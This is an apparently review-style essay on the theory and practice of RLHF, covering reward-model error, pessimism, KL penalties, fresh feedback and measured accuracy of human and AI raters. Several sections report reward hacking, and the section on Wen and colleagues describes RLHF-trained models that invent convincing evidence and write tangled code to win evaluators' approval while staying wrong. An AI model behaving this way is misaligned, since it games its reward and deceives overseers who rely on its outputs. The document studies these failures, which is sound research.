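A reward model fitted to finite data contains errors. Training then steers the policy towards the answers with the highest estimated rewards, which tend to be overestimates, so an error that barely matters on average can determine what the system does. Theorists have proved that a cautious learner can avoid this under certain conditions, but their guarantees assume that the learner is given a correct model of how raters choose, correct labels, or true rewards.

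The failure also occurs in experiments. Gao and colleagues measured it with a "gold" reward model, which stands in for people and supplies the true reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes their finding that, as training moves the policy further from its starting point, the estimated reward keeps rising while the gold reward rises and then falls.

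### A policy that trusts its estimate

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. In a language model, these could be the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, so that the learner only has to find the weights. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. Suppose there are d features and n comparisons. With probability 1 − δ,

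error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (α²n)),

where C is a constant and α is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the range of possible rewards. The error is the root-mean-square mistake in the estimated reward gaps, taken over the pairs that raters compared. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The four-action problem from the background section shows why this does not guarantee a good policy. Regret never disappears in that problem, where the true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

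| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Raters compare B with C once and use all the other comparisons on A and B. Those other comparisons provide information about the weight of feature 2 but not the weight of feature 1, which A and B share. When comparing B with C, the rater has a 27% chance of picking the worse answer, B. If that happens, the fitted weight of feature 1 is positive no matter how many times raters compare A with B, and the policy chooses A or B instead of D, with a regret of at least 1.

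### Pessimism and coverage

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest value that is still plausible given the data:

pessimistic value(π) = estimated value(π) − margin × ‖Σ^(−1/2) φ(π)‖.

Here φ(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, and the matrix Σ records how much each feature varied between the answers in a pair. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The last term is large for a policy that relies on features the comparisons rarely tested. With 10,000 comparisons in the example, this term is about 1 for D and about 100 for A and B.

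The proof is short. If the true weights lie within the margin, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The learner picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so the true value of its choice is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy. The regret is therefore no larger than the amount by which the learner marked down the best policy:

regret ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (α²n)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2) φ(π*)‖.

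The coverage condition requires the last factor, which describes how poorly the data cover the best policy π*, to stay bounded. The data need not cover every answer, or even include the best one. In the example, nobody judges D, but D has only feature 2, which the comparisons of A with B measure very well. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the same bound holds relative to any other policy they cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor on problems with the same coverage.

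Comparisons reveal only differences between answers, so the weight of a feature that every answer shares cancels out. The learner would then penalize all policies without limit for relying on that feature. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a fixed reference vector from every answer's features, ideally the feature vector most common in the data.

Caution can also reduce reward. Suppose two reward functions are plausible. Answer A is worth 1 under both, and B is worth 0.9 under one and 10 under the other. A learner that considers only the worst-case reward picks A. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead measures regret, which is how far each policy falls short of the best policy under the same plausible reward function. A's regret could be as high as 9 and B's at most 0.1, so a learner that minimizes worst-case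 regret picks B.

### Low average error and high regret

The pessimistic calculation is impractical for a large neural network, so developers usually train a reward model until its average error is small and then optimise a policy against it. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when this is safe. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below ε leads to a policy with regret below L, where error and regret are each measured as a fraction of their largest possible value.

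Any distribution that gives every answer some chance of appearing is safe if ε is small enough, but the required ε depends on the rarest answer. For a system that answers a single prompt, their sufficient condition comes down to

ε < L × (probability of the rarest answer) / √2.

If the rarest answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the developer will accept a regret of 10%, the average error must be below 0.0007% of the reward range. A language model can produce far rarer answers. An answer of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Fluri and colleagues show that this limit on the average error is tight up to a factor of √2, so it could not be much looser.

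For a fixed ε, the data are unsafe if any bad policy's answers make up less than a share ε of the data. A reward model can then give those answers almost arbitrarily high scores with little effect on its average error. Sometimes no distribution is safe. If there are 100 non-overlapping styles of harmful answer, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, whatever the developer collects. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. They also derive an exact test of whether a distribution is safe for optimisation without a penalty, but it requires knowing the true reward function.

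### What a penalty for divergence prevents

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀, training maximises

average estimated reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where λ is the penalty weight and KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy gives. Zhu and colleagues see such a penalty as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

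Suppose the starting policy gives one answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The reward model overrates this answer by 10 points and scores all the others correctly, so its average error is 10/10,000 = 0.001. Suppose also that the other answers are all equally good and this one is really 4 points worse. The reward model then scores it 6 points higher than the rest, so an unrestricted optimiser chooses it every time, with a regret of 4.

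The penalty for always choosing this answer is λ × log(10,000), or about 9.2λ. If the answer were really as good as the others, it would score 10 points higher, and switching to it would be worthwhile whenever λ was below about 1.09. When it is really 4 points worse, it scores only 6 points higher, and switching is worthwhile when λ is below about 0.65. The best policy under the penalty is usually a mixture that gives each answer with probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(estimated reward/λ).

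| Penalty weight λ | Chance of the overrated answer if it is as good as the others | Chance if it is 4 points worse | Average true reward lost in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 69% | 3.9% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 94% | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 4.0 |

Developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026). At λ = 0.1, the penalty for always choosing the rare answer is only 0.92 points, so a score one point above the others is enough to outweigh it.

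Rarer answers are more dangerous because the penalty for choosing them grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100 million adds 10,000 times less to the average error than one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the penalty for choosing it is only twice as large. Fluri and colleagues prove a more general result for any penalty weight. If the starting policy gives a low enough probability to at least one bad answer for every prompt, some reward model with a low error on the comparisons will lead to high regret. They also show that if the reward model is accurate enough and the starting policy can still be improved, the trained policy will be better than the starting one.

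The size of the largest errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the estimated reward as the true reward plus an error and examines how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x² that the error exceeds x. A policy could move one output in 10,000 to answers with errors above a million and leave the rest unchanged. This would raise the average estimated reward by about 100 points and add less than 0.002λ to the penalty. Training would then seem to succeed without making the system better. Optimising under the penalty does increase the true reward if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are extremely rare, and do not depend on the true reward. The overrated answer in the table violates the second condition, because the error occurs on a bad answer.

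### Other ways to be cautious

Some developers train several reward models and lower the reward for answers that the models score differently. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) review these ensembles in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and note that a policy can still exploit a misleading feature if all the models reward it. Disagreement does not reveal such an error, just as it does not reveal a bias that all raters share.

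Their own method needs only one reward model. Training samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The method calculates how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change before an answer moved to the other side of the average:

radius = (distance of the answer's score from the average) / (distance of its features from the average).

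An answer that scores 0.5 above the average and whose features lie 10 units from the average has a radius of 0.05. If the method allows for errors of up to 0.02 in the weights, it reduces this answer's influence on training by 0.02/0.05, or 40%. If the features were only 1 unit away, the reduction would be 4%. These calculations measure how sensitive a score is to small changes in the model, so they can miss a large error that the model makes with high confidence. In tests on summaries and general instructions, the method beat the alternatives in most settings, as judged by a gold reward model.

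### Fresh feedback on the current policy

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5, the trained policy gives the bad answer 94% of the time. Of the next 100 comparisons of its outputs, about 11 would be between the bad answer and an ordinary one, and raters would prefer the ordinary one 98% of the time. Refitting the reward model would remove most of the error.

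Kim and colleagues analyse this process for DPO. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target policy, R how far apart the two may be, and ε the error that the developer will accept in the policy's parameters. In the worst case, a learner that only ever sees comparisons of the starting policy's answers needs a number of comparisons of order

C/ε².

With fresh comparisons in each round, the number is of the order of the larger of

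R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε).

For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this means a million comparisons from the starting policy or about 39,000 fresh ones. Fresh comparisons are more efficient because each update moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the answers that matter. The first batch still needs about C comparisons, because raters can't compare useful answers until the policy produces some. Drawing half of each batch from a distribution chosen in advance to cover all the features removes the dependence on C and requires only two rounds.

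The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the target policy belongs to a known family, in which log-probabilities are linear in known features. If the source of feedback is biased, training converges to the biased preferences.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of fresh feedback raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 32.0% to 45.4%, while training on a fixed set of comparisons raised it to 41.3%. On a summarisation task, training on fixed data stopped helping early and then made the model worse. Reward models supplied the feedback, so the experiments test the effect of better coverage but not whether people would have given the same labels.

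*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a stronger result for a learner that repeatedly fits a reward model and optimises against it. Under conditions that include bounded rewards, the learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds it runs.

### Generalising to new prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study a different source of error, the finite number of training prompts. Their proof uses algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training prompt barely changes the learned policy's performance on any prompt. When this holds, performance on the training prompts predicts performance on new ones well. They show that the regret, measured with the drift penalty included, falls in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n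 is the number of training prompts.

This bound holds even when the training prompts don't cover every possible feature, as long as the part of any answer's features not seen in training shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. It also allows for imperfect optimisation, but to reach the 1/√n rate, the analysis uses n² steps of ordinary gradient ascent, or n⁴ steps when each step uses a single random prompt. With 10,000 prompts, that means 100 million or 10¹⁶ steps, respectively.

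Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF can learn policies that generalise from limited feedback. But their learner receives the true reward of every answer, so their theorem does not cover raters or errors in the reward model. They also assume that rewards are linear, and warn that relying on their bounds when rewards are not linear could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors in safety-critical uses.

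### Which kinds of reward can be learned

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) drops the assumption of linear rewards. Each answer is simply good or bad, and the true reward function belongs to a known, possibly infinite class. For each training prompt, the learner sees several answers from a starting model and is told correctly which are good. At test time, it must pick a good answer from a new set of candidates.

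Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class can be learned if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. To define this dimension, suppose we have d pairs of answers, each pair belonging to a prompt, and we mark one answer in each pair as good and the other as bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some choice of pairs allows each of the 2^d possible markings to match a reward function in the class.

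For example, suppose users either accept formal answers and reject casual ones on all prompts, or do the reverse on all prompts. Users could prefer either answer in a given pair, but that preference determines their preferences in every other pair, so the dimension is 1. If the preferred style could vary independently across infinitely many prompts, the dimension would be infinite and no finite dataset would be enough.

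The method first learns to pick out the good answer in a pair with one good and one bad answer, then holds a tournament among the candidates. If it judges every such pair correctly, each good answer beats all the bad ones, while a bad answer can beat only other bad ones. A good answer therefore wins the most comparisons.

If the starting model gives a good answer at least 10% of the time, 37 candidates are enough to keep the total error rate at 5% with sufficient training data. The number of training prompts needed is of order

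(k²/ε) × (d + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of candidates, ε the error rate and 1 − δ the probability that learning succeeds. For 37 candidates, a dimension of 10, and ε and δ of 5%, this comes to about 360,000 prompts, each with 37 labelled answers.

Hanneke and colleagues also show that pessimism can fail. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers. The first is guaranteed to be good on every prompt except one unknown prompt, where the second is guaranteed to be good instead. The other answer to each prompt may be good or bad. On a prompt not seen in training, neither answer is certain to be good, so a pessimistic learner rejects both. The tournament method still works because the dimension is 1.

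In another example from Hanneke and colleagues, any learner fails if it first fits a good-or-bad rule and then picks an answer the rule accepts. The answers to each prompt are numbered, and all those up to an unknown cutoff are good. A numerical score that falls as the answer's number rises would solve the problem, because the lowest-numbered candidate is always the safest choice. Since RLHF reward models give numerical scores, the example does not show that RLHF fails. They leave open whether numerical scores are always enough, and they have not extended their theorem to comparisons.

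### Which idealisations remain

| Result | What it drops | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, pessimism | Unlimited data | Bradley–Terry raters, linear rewards, exact optimisation |
| Fluri and colleagues, unsafe data | A perfect reward model | A single true reward function, exact optimisation |
| Kim and colleagues, fresh feedback | Unlimited data, a fixed set of comparisons | Bradley–Terry raters, a target policy in a known family |
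| Li and colleagues, stability | Unlimited prompts, exact optimisation | True rewards known to the learner, linear rewards |
| Hanneke and colleagues, alignment dimension | Unlimited data, linear rewards, a choice rule | Correct labels, a known class of reward functions, good answers that are not too rare |

The idealisations in the second row do not weaken its negative result, because a learner can fail even with these advantages. In the other rows, the guarantee may not hold if an assumption is false. None of the positive results protects a learner whose choice rule is wrong, and that error can mislead the learner even with unlimited data. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that an algorithm can have higher regret than necessary if it treats imperfect feedback as though it came from an ideal rater.

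### Worst cases and pretrained networks

Fluri and colleagues call data unsafe if even one reward model with a low average error would lead to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that model. But training a pretrained network does not select at random among the functions that fit the data. A reward model that has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in English will probably penalise them in French, and perhaps with emoji between the words, because it learned in pretraining that the texts mean much the same thing. Fluri and colleagues accept that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Their theorem about RLHF with a penalty has the same limitation, because it still allows any reward model with a low error.

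Optimisation tends to push a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. If the model badly overrates one answer in a million, random checks will probably miss it, but a policy trained to maximise the score may end up giving that answer to everyone. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as optimisation that concentrates on regions where the error is large and positive. The curve that Gao and colleagues measured shows that trained networks have such errors and that ordinary training finds them.

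The same curve rises before it falls, so in practice RLHF often improves a system at first. The theory explains why the improvement can reverse, but developers can't use it to predict when this will happen with a particular network. They can look for the turning point by collecting new judgements of the trained policy's answers, but this check depends on raters noticing flaws in answers that training has selected for their high scores.

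## How accurately people and experts judge AI output

Two people who judge the same AI output agree almost every time on some tasks and only about three times in four on others. The theory usually assumes that raters share one standard, that the noise in their judgements has a known form and, for error detection, that their labels are correct. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that experts with enough time come fairly close to correct labels on narrow questions, but hurried judgements of persuasive answers can be worse than guessing.

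### How often raters agree

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations. To grade 220 of the tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) had experts in the relevant occupation rank unlabelled work by AI models and human professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. If all experts shared one standard and erred independently at the same rate, each would pick the better work about 82% of the time. But the experts also judged style and layout, so some of the disagreement is probably a difference in taste.

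Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work experts could more easily tell from a professional's. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, because choices approach an even split as the gap in reward between two outputs shrinks. Experts may disagree more as models improve, even if their judgment is no worse.

Raw agreement is hard to compare across tasks, because two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa:

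kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, two physicians marked AI answers against the same 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. Raters in *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, agreed on 99.8% of pass-or-fail criteria. Both groups used written criteria, so having such criteria does not guarantee agreement. The medical criteria presumably left more to judgement.

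Experts in several other fields agree at levels closer to the physicians'. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts assessed AI answers in graph theory and reached kappas of 0.52 and 0.57 under two ways of prompting the models. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts reached 0.80 when they rated how soothing 60 responses were, but 0.40 when they rated endorsement. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in tax law graded 20 statements, and their intraclass correlation, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.37. These samples are small, and the true value for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

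### From agreement to accuracy

Mathematical proofs are a better test of accuracy, because a proof is either valid or not. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then

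0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%.

The assumption that the judges err independently may not hold. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and if an error is subtle enough for one expert to miss, another may well miss it too. If both judges made the same mistake on 5% of the proofs, they would still agree 90.4% of the time, but each would be wrong on nearly 10%.

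When experts label outputs for the earlier sampling test, wrongly rejecting correct outputs does more harm than overlooking errors. The test needed about 3,000 accurate labels to find an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If experts wrongly rejected 1% of correct outputs, those 3,000 labels would contain about 30 false alarms and only 3 real errors. Missing one real error in ten would only raise the number of labels needed by about a tenth.

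Trained annotators without specialist backgrounds can be much less accurate. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes the TRIVIA+ benchmark, for which 18 annotators judged whether a reference text, sometimes a very long one, supported each sentence of an AI answer. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 92% or higher, so some sentences probably misled both annotators.

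### Expertise and attention

Comparing the proof judges with these annotators is risky because their tasks were so different. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked several groups to do the same task, although it involved language rather than AI output. They had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other online workers and 80.8% for local students with relevant expertise. The recruitment site probably did not make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics, so developers who pay for experts may need to test them rather than rely on their self-descriptions.

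Some raters may not read the material at all. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) screened online workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be easy to see, but only 24% of the workers passed. If everyone who failed had answered at random, a 95% preference among those who passed would have shown up as 61% in the pooled data.

Raters who pay attention may still not hold their preferences firmly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which described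 Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment suggests that raters' explanations are poor evidence of why they chose an answer. It does not show that their original labels were wrong, because the swap happened after they had chosen. The participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's public preference dataset 56% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

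### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a system's errors harder for people to catch. They trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and the other to write programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

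| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

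*Source: Wen and colleagues. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.*

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. In the first row, evaluators judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than random guessing would. They were as careful as before, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs than they had before training.

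After training, the reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on a few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators could see all the code, but the flaw was practically impossible to find in ten minutes. The effect resembled the deceptive inflation that theory predicts for raters who see only part of what happened.

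The programming reward came from automatic tests rather than people. Wen and colleagues chose it to imitate their human evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests, and it agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another. When the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

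*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The experiment did not test whether evaluators could tell right answers from wrong ones, so it does not establish how large the 2024 effect would be in a current model.

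### Teaching raters to follow the choice rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get raters to follow a given rule for choosing between options, whereas developers usually adjust the rule to fit the raters. They taught people the rewards in a simple delivery game and asked them to compare short paths. They wanted people to judge either by a path's points (partial return) or by the quality of its moves (regret).

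One of three interventions displayed each path's return or regret beside it. Another taught people to calculate that quantity before they began choosing between paths. The simplest changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

| Intervention | Target rule | People in test and control groups | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
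|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters | Return | 10 and 10 | Yes | No |
| Train raters | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No clear change | Yes |
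| Change the question | Return | 9 and 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The third row shows that raters can follow a rule closely and still give feedback that is hard to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to partial returns leaving the reward ambiguous. They suspect that people in the sixth row's experiment were tired from calculating regret and then learning a new game. The control group's choices already fitted regret quite well, which also left less room for improvement.

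In a further test, the researchers added tunnels that sent the player to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the points collected and the value of the position reached. Instead, the question moved people's choices significantly towards regret. The wording of a question clearly affects people's choices, but the effect is hard to predict.

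The interventions assume that a person's values stay the same while the way they express them changes. The researchers could check this assumption in a game because they had taught its rewards, but nobody can display the true regret of a business plan. The method also applies mainly to agents that carry out long tasks, where the two rules can differ.

### What wrong labels do to error detectors

Developers use labels both to train error detectors and to measure how well they work. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* examines both uses on TRIVIA+. One of its detectors is a language model that judges answers after seeing three labelled examples. Its F1 score was 0.69 against verified human labels but 0.93 against a language model's labels, which were only 75% accurate. It probably scored higher against the model's labels because it made many of the same mistakes as the labelling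 model, and each shared mistake counted as a success.

Random errors had the opposite effect. When the researchers flipped 15% of the test labels at random, the detector's measured score fell to 0.61, although the detector had not changed. A developer could therefore mistake a mediocre detector for an excellent one or underrate it, depending on who made the labelling mistakes.

Label noise had a smaller effect on training. A detector scored 0.66 when its weights were trained on clean labels and 0.63 to 0.64 when they were trained on noisy ones. The score of the detector that saw only three examples hardly changed. Errors that depend on the item did about as much harm in training as random flips, although the paper's introduction describes them as especially harmful. The length of the reference text had a larger effect. Every detector's F1 score was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on texts of more than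 5,000 characters than on short ones.

Wu found that mislabeled preference data can damage a reward model with little effect on its accuracy. Swapping 10% of the labels in a preference dataset lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but swapping 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. For a larger model, halving the gap took 33%. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so it doesn't reflect how strongly the model prefers that answer. The effect also depended on which labels were swapped. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the small model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps affected the clearest pairs.

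### Evaluators with AI assistance

If people cannot check an answer unaided, an AI system might help them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested this with questions that required specialist knowledge. In the first study, 192 people discussed the questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Someone who copied the model's answers would have scored 75%, so an assisted evaluator must score higher than that to add anything.

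In the second study, people searched the internet to check the model's long answers, and one group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had more hopeful results, and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

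Assistance worked better in a legal task where reviewers could check the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied requests for a court to rule against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that cited the relevant documents raised reviewers' accuracy by 6% and cut their time by more than 25%. It reduced errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt, by 62%. The citations may explain the difference from Recchia's result, since a reviewer can look up a figure in a document without trusting the assistant's argument.

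Partway through the project, Dekoninck and colleagues gave the proof judges AI summaries that pointed out possible gaps but offered no verdict. The judges reported working faster and finding errors more accurately. Their agreement with the AI model's own verdicts did not increase significantly, which is some evidence that the model had not simply persuaded them. Expert scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also said that AI reviews made valid points that human reviewers had missed. One of them found the AI reviews strong on technical matters but thought that some human comments could come only from long experience.

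People do not always act on the mistakes they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts gave a planted error less support than a correct assessment 77% of the time, but they rarely revised their own ratings. If developers train on those ratings, experts' doubts have no effect unless they lead to a changed score.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

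Developers can also have experts write the criteria and an AI grader apply them, which works well when the criteria are simple. In *MKA*, the grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of criteria. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an AI grader and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 medical items, although all the answers came from one model.

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that agreement between AI judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Agreement depends heavily on the standard of comparison. For example, one judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

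AI graders can notice a flaw and still give the wrong score. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that, on university-level proofs, they would identify a fatal error but still award generous partial credit, whereas human experts treated a broken step as undermining the whole proof. A system trained to earn this partial credit could learn to surround a broken step with correct statements. A clearer scoring rule might fix the grading.

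Automatic checks deliver a verdict without human judgement, but people still have to choose what to check. The weak programming tests in the 2024 experiment gave consistent verdicts and still rewarded bad code. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem can also miss faulty reasoning. When Dekoninck and colleagues also required a valid proof, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8%. A formal proof checker such as Lean catches invalid proofs by verifying every step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

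AI judges can partly fill the gap between quick tests and human experts. GPT-5 judged 90.8% of the proofs in the corpus correctly, about as often as a second human judge agreed with the first. Having an AI judge rank several attempts at each problem and pick the best raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 47%.

### Which assumptions each kind of feedback meets

Laboratories combine these sources. For GDPval, OpenAI still recommends expert comparison over its own automated grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time and could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks. The GDPval paper, by Patwardhan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI measures its models but not what feedback it trains them on. Wen and colleagues report that companies also use crowdsourced votes to train, evaluate and advertise models. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper is more specific about training and gives separate figures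 for written answers, rankings and prompts without human labels.

Preference datasets often omit information that the theory requires. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they do not reliably include rater identities, which a learner needs to compare raters' biases, and they usually omit what each rater had seen beforehand and how long the rater had been working. Labelling disturbing material may change how a worker then ranks chatbot answers, though nobody has yet measured this effect in RLHF data.

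| Feedback | Assumption it comes closest to meeting | Assumption it is most likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from online workers or users | Plentiful comparisons | Raters read carefully and share one standard |
| Comparisons by experts | Raters understand the work | Plentiful data |
| AI graders with expert criteria | A consistent standard applied to many outputs | The grader's errors are independent of the trained model's |
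| Tests of code or final answers | The same output always gets the same verdict | The check covers everything that matters |
| Formal proof checkers | Correct labels | The formal statement means what people intended |

The time comparisons take explains much of this pattern. At the pace of the GDPval experts, one person would need about a year and a half of full-time work to make 3,000 comparisons.
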